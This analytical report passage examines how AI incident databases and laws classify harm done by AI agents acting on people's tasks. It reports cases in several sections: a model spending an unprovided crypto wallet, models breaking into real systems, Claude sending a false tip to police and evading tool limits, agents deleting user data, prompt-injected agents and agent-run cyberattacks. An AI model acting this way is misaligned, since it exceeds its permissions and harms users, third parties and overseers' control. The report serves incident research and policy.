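Neither the MIT pilot nor RiskNet reports separate results for delegated harm. The pilot used ten incidents chosen to cover the seven domains, and RiskNet's scores cover incidents of every kind. If delegated harm made up 5% of a sample, coders could disagree about every such case and still agree on 95% of the sample.

The MIT group has planned a larger study for some time. Mylius mentioned a further validation study in April 2025, when spot checks suggested that the tool's severity ratings were off by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. In June 2026, the group said that experts would review more incidents and that it would set some aside to check later versions of the tracker. In November, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's home page, still described a systematic validation study as incomplete. On its timeline page,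 the group reported that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promised an article on the subject.

A larger sample would help, but a test of delegated harm also needs the right cases. Researchers could compare agreement on incidents in which an agent did harm while working on a person's task with agreement on incidents that involved no delegation. The study of children's incidents double-coded 150 cases in total. With that many delegated cases, 70% agreement would have a confidence interval of about 62% to 77%. Researchers could find difficult cases the way *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) did. It used three language models to vote on each of 6,639 incidents and marked those they disagreed on. These cases would need a separate score, because they would make agreement look worse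 than it is in the database as a whole.

Several people should then code every case without seeing a model's suggestions. Mengesha and colleagues recommend strengthening their own test with at least five raters per topic, a second model and a second run. The researchers should publish kappa and the full table of matches separately for entity, intent and timing, and separately for delegated and other harm. They should also ask each coder to write down whose decision and whose goal the labels refer to. Otherwise, two coders who both choose "Intentional" for the invented flood would count as agreeing even if they had different parties in mind. The MIT tool already writes a short justification for each label, so researchers could check the model's answers for the same problem.

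Some of the test cases should be invented and include all the facts, because real reports often omit the agent's instructions. If coders agreed on the invented cases but not on the real ones, the main problem would be missing information. If they disagreed on both, the researchers could give half the coders an extra rule specifying whose goal counts. If those coders then agreed about intent more than the others did, that would suggest a gap in the definitions, which the MIT group could fix without waiting for better news reports.

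## What the published statistics show and how far coding can move them

Nobody has measured how often coders disagree about delegated harm, but the share of delegated cases in a database limits how much those disagreements can change its totals. If delegated cases make up 5% of a database, changing how they are coded can move the Human share by at most five percentage points. The most widely used totals by cause come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, so the limit depends on how the tracker assigns its labels and how many of its incidents involve agents.

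### From news reports to labels

In the version of the tracker's software that Mylius described in April 2025, the language model handled each incident in two separate requests. In one, it summarised the incident, listed the harms and chose the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the other, it rated the severity of each harm, using only a structured list of harms because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. The causal labels are not shielded from that commentary, so a headline about a "rogue" agent could still affect whether the model chooses Human or AI.

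The tool also stores a confidence rating for each incident. In its June 2025 update notes, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) lists several additions that could help classify delegated harm. Each incident now has a diagram of potential causes and notes on ambiguities and alternative interpretations. A new national security assessment includes a rating for autonomy. An analyst looking up the shelter volunteer's invented flood might find both the volunteer and the agent listed as potential causes.

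The entity and intent charts leave out this detail because they count one label per axis. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a database for agent failures, compares the fields that existing databases require. It marks agent-related fields in the MIT tracker as "not explicit", meaning that the tracker's core documented schema does not require them. The tracker's main charts therefore don't show the delegated share directly.

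The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested that future versions could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing only one. For example, the model might score the invented flood 0.6 for AI and 0.4 for Human, and the yearly totals could add up these fractions. This would suit delegated harm better than the present method, though the model would still need a rule for dividing the blame.

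The tool's labels can also change after publication. The June 2025 update relabelled the whole dataset so that old and new incidents would be comparable. A year later the tracker was using Claude Sonnet 4, and the MIT group planned to relabel everything again with a newer model and revised instructions. Relabelling keeps each chart consistent from year to year, but figures published at different times may not be comparable.

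### What the tracker shows

According to the tracker's overview page on the MIT AI Risk Repository website, about half of all incidents are intentional. The largest domain is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its incidents are in the fraud, scams and targeted manipulation subdomain. An earlier version of the page, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave more exact figures.

| Measure | Earlier version of the tracker |
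|---|---|
| Intentional | 51% of incidents |
| Malicious actors, all years | 35% (426 incidents) |
| Malicious actors, 2025 only | 57% |
| AI system safety and failures, all years | 22% |
| Fraud within the malicious actors domain | 77% (329 of 426) |

If 426 incidents made up 35% of the total, that version covered about 1,200 incidents. Since 51% were intentional and 35% fell in the domain for malicious actors, at least 16% were intentional but outside that domain. These could include cases where a company deliberately used AI to monitor its workers. The intentional share is therefore a poor substitute for the misuse share, even without considering agents.

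The tracker's timeline page, also on the MIT AI Risk Repository website, reports that the shares of incidents labeled intentional and Human rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud and scams also rose, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all incidents. The page's written findings give no yearly percentages for entity or intent, and their trends stop at 2025. The nearest published count of entity labels comes from the AIID's hosted copy, in which 28% of 988 incidents are labeled Human.

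Misuse still seems to make up about half of the incidents that AIID editors add, based on a rough count from their own groupings for 2026. Of the 109 incidents that Atherton listed for February to April, 54 (50%) concern scams, political influence, synthetic sexual abuse or cyber misuse. In the May-to-July batch, scams, political influence and synthetic sexual abuse make up 64 of 148 incidents (43%), or 75 (51%) if the whole group for agents and cybersecurity counts as misuse. Most of these incidents involve people using AI deliberately, but a few are chatbot errors, such as Grok calling a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Editors batch incidents by the date they added them, not the date they happened, so the batches cannot extend the tracker's yearly trend.

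Some of the tracker's findings have changed between versions. An earlier timeline from the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed both false information and fraud as rising, but the current one lists only fraud. The share of incidents the tool classes as high-risk under the EU AI Act has fallen from 35% to 26%. Because the total grew from about 1,200 incidents to 1,600, the number of high-risk incidents is roughly 420 in both versions. Either almost none of the 400 additional incidents were high-risk, or the tool moved some old ones into other categories. Relabelling seems more likely, since the MIT group has been revising its instructions for those risk levels.

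Counting incidents instead of harm can also understate large increases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. But their estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each describe many conversations.

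### How the press has used the figures

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article for Time, is the most detailed press account of the tracker's results. It reports that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, deepfake video has featured in more incidents than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

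The eightfold rise is in the number of incidents attributed to malicious actors, not in their share of all incidents. The article says that total incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, a 2.25-fold increase, and that the total for 2025 had passed the 2024 figure by October. If the eightfold rise covers the same period, the malicious share grew less than fourfold. Booth does mention that the MIT tool had not been fully validated, and quotes Atherton's view that part of the rise in incidents reflects closer media scrutiny.

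Booth relies on the domain labels, not the entity and intent labels. A new rule for choosing between Human and AI would therefore not change the eightfold figure, though a new rule for assigning delegated harm to a domain could.

The Guardian's article on deepfake fraud drew instead on the AIID's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. In it, Atherton reviewed 108 new incidents and called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". That description was an editor's reading of the cases, so the tracker's coding could not have distorted it, although the editors' choice of what to research could have.

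### Why the Human share rose

The Human share may be rising because people have committed more fraud with deepfakes, or at least because the press has reported more of it. It may also be rising because AI agents have begun to carry out harm that the tracker attributes to the people who gave them their tasks. In that case, part of the rise would reflect delegation, and the charts would not show the growing role of AI systems.

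We can compare these explanations using the AI Incident Database, where at least 73 incidents have the system label "AI agent systems". The table sorts them by incident number, which roughly follows the order in which editors added them.

| Incident numbers | When added | Incidents with the agent label | Share of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1253 | Before November 2025 | 3 | Under 1% |
| 1254–1361 | November 2025 to January 2026 | 1 | 1% |
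| 1362–1470 | February to April 2026 | 6 | 6% |
| 1471–1618 | May to July 2026 | 8 | 5% |
| 1619–1846 | From August 2026 | 55 | 24% |

Only four of the incidents added by the end of January 2026 have the agent label. Globaia, citing the AI Index, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025. Even if all four happened that year and the tracker filed them all under Human, they would have raised the Human share for 2025 by only about one percentage point. If the editors had missed four of every five agent cases, the effect would still be under six points. By comparison, malicious actors' share of incidents was 22 points higher in 2025 than across all years.

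The scam records also support the deepfake explanation. The roundups for February to July list 49 incidents as scams or impersonation, and none has the agent label. Most describe a fake video or a cloned voice, which a person can make and post without having an agent carry out the fraud.

This evidence is incomplete because reporters seldom know what software a scammer used. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. In some of those cases, an agent might have found the victims and written the messages, as in the charity fraud. But for the second explanation to be right, a very large number of agents must have gone unnoticed, most of them before agents became common. Deepfake fraud and the attention it received probably explain most of the rise up to 2025.

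### Where the agent incidents are

Since August 2026, the share of incident numbers that belong to cases with the agent label has risen to almost a quarter. Some of this increase comes from editors' attention and from companies disclosing several cases at once. Some may also come from editors using the label more consistently, because older agent cases often lack it. For example, it is missing from Incident 1412, in which a security company's autonomous agent reportedly got into a McKinsey database, and from Incident 1442, a cloud outage that reportedly involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The total of 73 is therefore probably too low.

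Whether agent incidents appear to be rising can depend on how the editors group them. Atherton's roundup for February to April has seven incidents under agentic workflow failures and a separate group of five for cybersecurity and malicious use. The next roundup has a single group of 11 for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Comparing only the two agent headings gives a rise from seven to 11. Adding the cybersecurity group to the earlier figure gives a slight fall, from 12 to 11, even though the later roundup had more incidents overall.

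Judging by their titles and summaries, the 73 incidents fall into these groups.

| What happened | Numbers up to 1618 | Numbers 1619–1846 |
|---|---|---|
| People used agents for attacks, other crimes or weapons work | 4 | 15 |
| Outsiders manipulated someone else's agent | 1 | 1 |
| Agents apparently run by AI developers or testers acted outside their task | 2 | 23 |
| Agents deleted or damaged users' data, or tried to | 6 | 5 |
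| Other | 5 | 11 |

Few of these incidents have published MIT labels, but the definitions suggest where most would go. The 19 cases of deliberate attacks and similar acts fit the domain for malicious actors. The 36 cases in which data was lost or a developer's or tester's agent went too far mostly fit the domain for AI system safety and failures. The "Other" row, where not all cases are clearly delegated harm, includes an unauthorised purchase, an email an assistant sent without approval, and a layoff process at Meta that allegedly selected too many employees on protected leave.

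If coders followed these natural readings, they would count about 16 of the 55 newest cases as Human and most of the rest as AI. The recent agent incidents would then tend to lower the Human share for 2026 rather than inflate it, as the second explanation predicts they would.

### How far a coding rule can move the totals

An illustrative set of 100 incidents contains 50 frauds by people, 30 AI failures and 20 delegated harms. In this example, coders agree on every fraud and every failure and apply one rule to all the delegated cases.

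| Rule for delegated harm | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whoever gave the task | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Choose whoever carried out the harm | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Choose "Other" because both contributed | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The choice of coding rule alone moves the Human share from 50%, equal to the AI share, to 70%, more than twice the AI share. The coders make no mistakes under any rule, so kappa would be 1 in every row.

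In general, if h is the share of clear human cases and d is the share of delegated cases, then

h ≤ Human share ≤ h + d

so the range is exactly as wide as the delegated share. If only five of the 100 illustrative incidents were delegated, the rule could move the Human share by five points at most. The difference between the Human and AI shares can move by twice as much, because every case that leaves one side joins the other. With 20 delegated cases, people lead AI by 40 points or by none.

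The AIID's agent label gives a rough value for d. The label covers 73 of at most 1,846 incidents in the whole database, or about 4%, so a rule for coding agents could move the overall Human share by about four points. For incidents added since August 2026, the same calculation gives 24 points. These figures are extremes, since few coders would blame Bruno Lemos when an agent deleted Lemos's own database, or Claude Code alone for the GTG-1002 campaign.

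The range is widest for cyberattacks. The hosted MIT labels put 283 incidents in the domain for malicious actors. Fraud accounts for 193 of them and disinformation and surveillance for 84, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Suppose the tracker added to that last subdomain the 19 incidents in which people used agents for attacks and similar acts, and that people carried out the existing six without agents. Delegated cases would then make up 19 of 25 incidents, and the Human share could be anywhere from 24% to 100%, depending on how the coding rule treated those cases.

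Cyberattacks are too rare in the AIID for this to change the overall figures much, but other databases contain more of them. RiskNet, which Zhang and colleagues built mainly from large collections of English and Chinese news, has 54,386 incidents, of which 18% fall in the same subdomain and only 12% are fraud. If agents came to carry out most cyberattacks, the rule for delegated harm could change RiskNet's overall Human share by well over ten percentage points.

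Whether to blame the user or the AI tool is a question that predates agents, and it may currently affect the tracker's totals more than they do. At least 127 of the 988 incidents with hosted MIT labels are both AI and Intentional. Many of these may be cases in which a person used an AI system to do harm and the language model labeled the system as the cause. If a person held the harmful goal in all 127 and the rule were to choose that person, the Human share would rise from 28% to 41%. This 13-point shift is about three times what the agent label implies for the whole database.

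### Random errors

Coders and language models also make ordinary mistakes. Two rates determine how these affect a share. Sensitivity is the chance that an incident AI really caused gets the label AI. Specificity is the chance that any other incident gets some other label. The share that appears in the statistics is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

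The first term covers AI incidents that the coder labels correctly, and the second covers other incidents that the coder mislabels as AI.

Suppose, as an illustration, that sensitivity is 0.7, specificity is 0.9, and the true AI share doubles from 20% to 40%.

| True AI share | AI incidents labelled AI | Other incidents labelled AI | Observed AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 × 20% = 14% | 0.1 × 80% = 8% | 22% |
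| 40% | 0.7 × 40% = 28% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 34% |

The statistics would show a rise of 12 points instead of 20. These errors multiply every change by the same factor, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.6 here. They don't reverse a trend as long as that factor is positive and sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

An analyst who knows both rates can undo the effect:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

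An observed share of 34% gives (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.6, or 40%. This correction requires sensitivity and specificity, which cannot be worked out from the accuracy figures researchers usually publish. The model that labelled all of RiskNet's incidents matched experts on 80% of entity labels in testing. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8, a true rise from 20% to 40% would appear as a rise from 32% to 44%. The change shrinks by the same factor as before, but both observed shares are now too high. Other combinations of sensitivity and specificity also fit an accuracy of 80% and would give different results.

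The rates may also change as the incidents change. Suppose, again for illustration, that the true AI share stays at 40%, but agent cases become more common and are harder to recognise, so sensitivity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The observed AI share would drop from 34% to 26%, and AI would wrongly appear to be causing a smaller part of the harm than before.

### Consistent rules

The formula assumes that every incident has a true label, but delegated harm has none until someone chooses a rule for classifying it. Coders can then apply that rule perfectly and still produce a misleading trend, because it puts every new delegated case in the same category.

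In this illustrative example, delegated harm grows from 2% to 22% of incidents, while the ratio of clear human cases to clear AI failures stays the same.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Clear human cases | 60 | 48 |
| Clear AI failures | 38 | 30 |
| Delegated harm | 2 | 22 |
| Human share if coders choose whoever gave the task | 62% | 70% |
| Human share if coders choose whoever carried out the harm | 60% | 48% |

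For the same events, the share of harm attributed to people grows over time under one coding rule and shrinks under the other. Random coding errors can't explain these opposite trends, because they would only have made the change look smaller. Better training for coders, a stronger model or a larger sample would not resolve the difference, because each label is correct under the rule that produced it.

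The advice to rely on trends works only if biases are stable and so cancel out. A coding rule can bias the figures by as much as the delegated share of incidents, so the bias stays stable only if that share does. The share was probably small and fairly steady up to 2025, when few recorded incidents involved agents, but the AIID's newest incidents suggest that it no longer is.

A database could deal with this by publishing the Human share under both rules for each year. In the example, it would report 60–62% for the early year and 48–70% for the later one, so readers would see that the share might have risen or fallen. In their own framework, Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "unclassifiable" when the evidence cannot settle it.

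## Counts published by AI developers and required by law

AI developers hold some of the evidence that news reports lack. Their transcripts, or records of an agent's work, can show what a person asked for, what the agent did and often the reasoning the model wrote down. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them because it missed some tests in which the models could reach the internet.

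Transcripts don't show everything, so a developer could read every appeal the shelter volunteer's agent wrote and still not know that there had been no flood. Automated monitoring also misses cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Developers also tend to sort cases into misuse or model misbehaviour before they publish anything. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models covered only threats "caused largely by model actions" and left out those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. That limit is sensible for a report about whether models can be trusted. But deciding what counts as "largely" or "central" takes the same judgement as applying the MIT rule about the main cause, and the developer makes that judgement before outsiders see the case.

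### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest published set of misuse cases from a developer's own records. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers chose these accounts because they knew enough about what the users had done to classify it. Anthropic banned other accounts for breaking the same rules during that year, so 832 is not a total for cyber misuse of Claude.

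The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, which suggests that at least some of the rise is real, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The percentages measure risk among the selected accounts and don't show how common attacks had become.

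The rating comes from the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. ARiES adds three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues also want to know about cases where the user has no harmful intent, such as an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working cyberweapon.

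Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and all three have equal weight. The inexperienced user might get 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, while adding them gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 on a scale of 100. A malicious expert who got little help from the model could also score 50. The score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but a high score doesn't show that the user wanted harm or that the agent made the decisions. The rise from 33% to 56% is therefore not a change in the misuse share or the autonomy share.

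The type of product is also a poor measure of delegation, because someone can use an agent and still direct every step. About 80% of the users had misused the agent Claude Code, but there was no statistically significant difference between their risk scores and those of people who used only the chat interface or the programming interface.

### The gap in MITRE ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, to classify what the users did. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next without a person. The group behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. The researchers attributed the difference to how much of the operation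 the agent ran by itself.

The method makes the perfect fit less surprising. The researchers summarized each account's activity and extracted individual techniques from the summary. This splits an operation into steps, and each step can fit a category even if nothing records who chose their order. Similarly, a list of the tools used in a burglary wouldn't show who planned it.

The ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 describes how much the attackers delegated to AI, but only in its text. MITRE lists each step under an ordinary technique, usually with the phrase "the adversary used Claude Code". MITRE adds in the text that the agents worked with minimal human involvement and that a person approved the data theft beforehand. An analyst could count campaigns involving AI by using ATT&CK's category for attackers who obtain AI tools, but would have to read each description to find out how much the attackers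 delegated.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which used version 18 of ATT&CK, said the company was discussing possible changes with MITRE. Version 19 was already out by then, and its main section, on enterprise systems, had 222 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Version 20, released on 13 October, raised that total to 227 and included "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.

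The new version does not clearly fill the gap. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and anti-automation evasion as new techniques. Prompt injection means giving an AI system instructions that its operator would not want it to follow, so the two injection categories should help classify cases of hijacked agents such as Cline's. None of the three techniques covers an agent that runs an attack for the person who sent it, and MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention such a category. Other additions in the release could cover part of what Guru and colleagues wanted.

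### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Developers publish cases of model misbehaviour separately. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six reports and a framework for future ones. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI's disclosure page had 19 cases by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

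Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In October it added four cases, two of which it rated as critical. It had learned of three of the four only in August or September. A monthly chart drawn up in July would therefore have missed much of the peak. The peak may partly reflect which months OpenAI searched most thoroughly.

One of these cases shows how transcripts can help a coder. During a test in June, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". With this record, a coder could label the case AI and, judging by the agent's goal, Intentional, more confidently than a news story would usually allow. Such evidence may become scarcer.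 Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of a newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

OpenAI's 19 cases are also a selection. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents reportedly made to a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company chose not to disclose the episode because it was similar to cases it had already shared. A count that leaves out repeats can't show how often a failure happens, and it leaves out the most cases for the most common failures. Omitting repeats might be reasonable if the aim were to illustrate each kind of failure once.

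Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups its cases into four categories: Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and getting around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September.

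Those break-ins were delegated harm, although Anthropic published them as a matter of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. The models were told to attack a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. Anthropic calls their actions misaligned but says the models kept to their exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. People set the goal and left the connection open, but the models attacked real systems, so the MIT entity label is as disputable here as it was for the Hugging Face break-in.

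### Why the two sets of figures cannot be added

Unlike press reports, developers' records can be used to calculate an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, or 21%. The number of runs is known, so a change in press interest or in the amount of testing would not distort the figure. It applies only to a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards switched off and internet access switched on, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

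The publications count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Banned accounts | 832 |
| OpenAI's disclosure page, as reported by Forlini | Published cases | 19 |
| Anthropic, 9 September | Break-ins during tests | 4 |
| Anthropic, 9 October | Categories of behaviour | 4 |
| Anthropic, 23 October | Test runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 of 43 |

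The 832 accounts and OpenAI's 19 cases can't be combined into a meaningful misuse share, because an account, a case and a report are not comparable units. Counting each account and each case as one incident gives a misuse share of 98%. But editors of the AI Incident Database once gave a whole Anthropic report on misuse a single incident ID. If they did the same with the study of banned accounts and gave each OpenAI case its own ID, misuse would make up one of 20 incidents, or 5%.

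Even if Anthropic and OpenAI counted the same unit, their figures would not be comparable. The periods they cover overlap only from January to March 2026. Anthropic selected accounts whose users' activity it could describe in detail, while OpenAI left out at least one episode because it resembled others. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's count belonged to customers, but the first six OpenAI cases came from training or evaluation.

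Delegated harm could also appear in both sets or in neither. Forlini includes in misalignment actions that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The charity fraudster's agent fits that description if its developer forbids fraud, even though the agent did what its user wanted. The developer could ban the fraudster's account and also report the agent's behaviour as misalignment. In the volunteer's case, there might be no malicious user to ban, and a search of the developer's own tests would not find the invented flood.

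Comparing developers is just as risky. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A chart by company would show seven times as many incidents for Anthropic as for OpenAI, but the difference would mostly reflect how much each company had published in the documents METR searched.

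### What two laws would count

Mandatory reporting could reduce this selection, but the totals would depend on each law's definition of a reportable incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definitions in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
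- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. The EU law instead defines a "serious incident" by its result, regardless of who, if anyone, intended it. An incident or malfunction counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

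The table applies both definitions to invented cases, assuming that each law covers the agent involved.

| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's agent takes money from forty people | No | Only if the loss is serious harm to property |
| A volunteer's agent raises money with an invented flood | No | Only if the loss is serious harm to property |
| An attacker orders an agent to shut down a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies | Probably not, unless it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
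| A hospital's own agent shuts down the equipment against orders, and a patient dies | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | Yes |
| An agent deceives its developer to escape monitoring and harms nobody | Yes, if it meets the conditions on testing and catastrophic risk | No |

The EU definition treats the two fundraising agents alike and the two hospital deaths alike. This makes it easier to apply to delegated harm, especially at short notice. Reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and investigators may not know by then who sent an agent or why. OpenAI identified its own test as the source of the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it. But readers could not tell from a total of serious incidents how many involved misuse unless the reports recorded intent separately.

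SB 53 separates some causes but sets a different threshold for each. A loss of control qualifies if it injures even one person, while an attack that someone orders an agent to carry out would usually have to involve a catastrophic risk. Suppose one person dies in each of ten attacks ordered by users and ten losses of control, and none of these incidents involves a catastrophic risk. Developers would report all 20 under the EU definition but only the ten losses of control under SB 53. Loss of control would then account for 100% of the incidents reported in California, although it caused 50% of all 20.

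Most of what developers now disclose voluntarily may fall below both thresholds. Anthropic said its October cases had minimal impact, so they are unlikely to qualify as serious incidents in the EU. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the events on the German forum either. He wants lawmakers to expand those laws. Even a wider duty to report would not reveal cases that developers have not yet found, as with the three that OpenAI took months to notice.

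## Schemes that record delegation in separate fields

When a database has a single field for cause, an editor has to choose between the person and the agent, even with a full account of the incident. Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 divide that field into parts. They differ in which parts they cover and in how often a coder can fill them in.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Five researchers at the software company Anaconda describe it in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. Each record must include a link to a source and a supporting quotation.

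In Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a public website, coders record who acted, how, what the agent could access, whether a safeguard held and whether real harm followed. The field for who acted has four possible values. The agent acted in 380 records. In 69, the AI system was the target; in 36, a person acted on something an AI had produced; and in two, the source had only drawn a response from the system.

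A separate field, the class, records how the event came to light.

| Class | Meaning | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | A failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A vulnerability that someone reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | A test led by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Harm counts as real only if an actual party suffered consequences. Of the 184 records that meet this condition, half are attacks in the wild and 47% are safety failures. These shares cover only what people chose to disclose, and the researchers warn against using them to estimate how common each kind of event is.

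AIR can separate cases that the MIT labels may merge. It would record "agent acted" for both the charity fraud and the shelter volunteer's invented flood, but it would classify the fraud as in the wild and begun through misuse, and the flood as a safety failure. If an outsider hijacked the volunteer's agent through a web page, AIR would record indirect prompt injection. It has no field for the volunteer's instructions to the agent, so a reader would have to find those in the source.

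Coders also choose one of four levels of autonomy: assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. They base the level on what the agent did in the event rather than on the product's advertised abilities. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but within a task that a user had given it.

Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This rise does not show that autonomy causes harm, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. When the researchers reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of classes, the shares no longer rose steadily and were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

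There is limited evidence that AIR's labels are reliable. One curator assigned or settled the first labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. The researchers rightly don't report inter-rater agreement, because the second person wasn't coding independently. They did flag 113 records (23%) in which it was debatable who acted. The agent acted in 78% of all records as coded, including 315 that weren't flagged. Its share could be anywhere from 65%, if it acted in none of the flagged records, to 88%, if it acted in all of them.

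The sources don't show how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's tool access is unknown in all of them. The researchers leave both fields out of their analysis.

They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells products for securing agents and could benefit from a long list of failures. Separating demonstrations from real harm protects well against exaggeration, because only 38% of the records then count as harm, but having independent coders recode a sample would protect better.

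### The OECD's levels of autonomy

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments could use for incident reports. One optional criterion is the AI system's "maximum autonomy level". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the OECD's four levels.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Human support | It recommends, and only a person decides whether to act |
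| Human-in-the-loop | It suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person steps in |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement |

A system's maximum level of autonomy describes the system more than the event. An agent that can work alone would be given the highest level even if a person had approved every step of a fraud, so AIR's rule is better suited to classifying delegated harm.

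The OECD's incident monitor displays these levels on many of its entries. The OECD says a language model writes each entry's metadata when the entry first goes online, using three news articles chosen by the ranking of their outlets. The OECD doesn't mention the autonomy level by name in its methodology, but the model probably assigns it in the same step.

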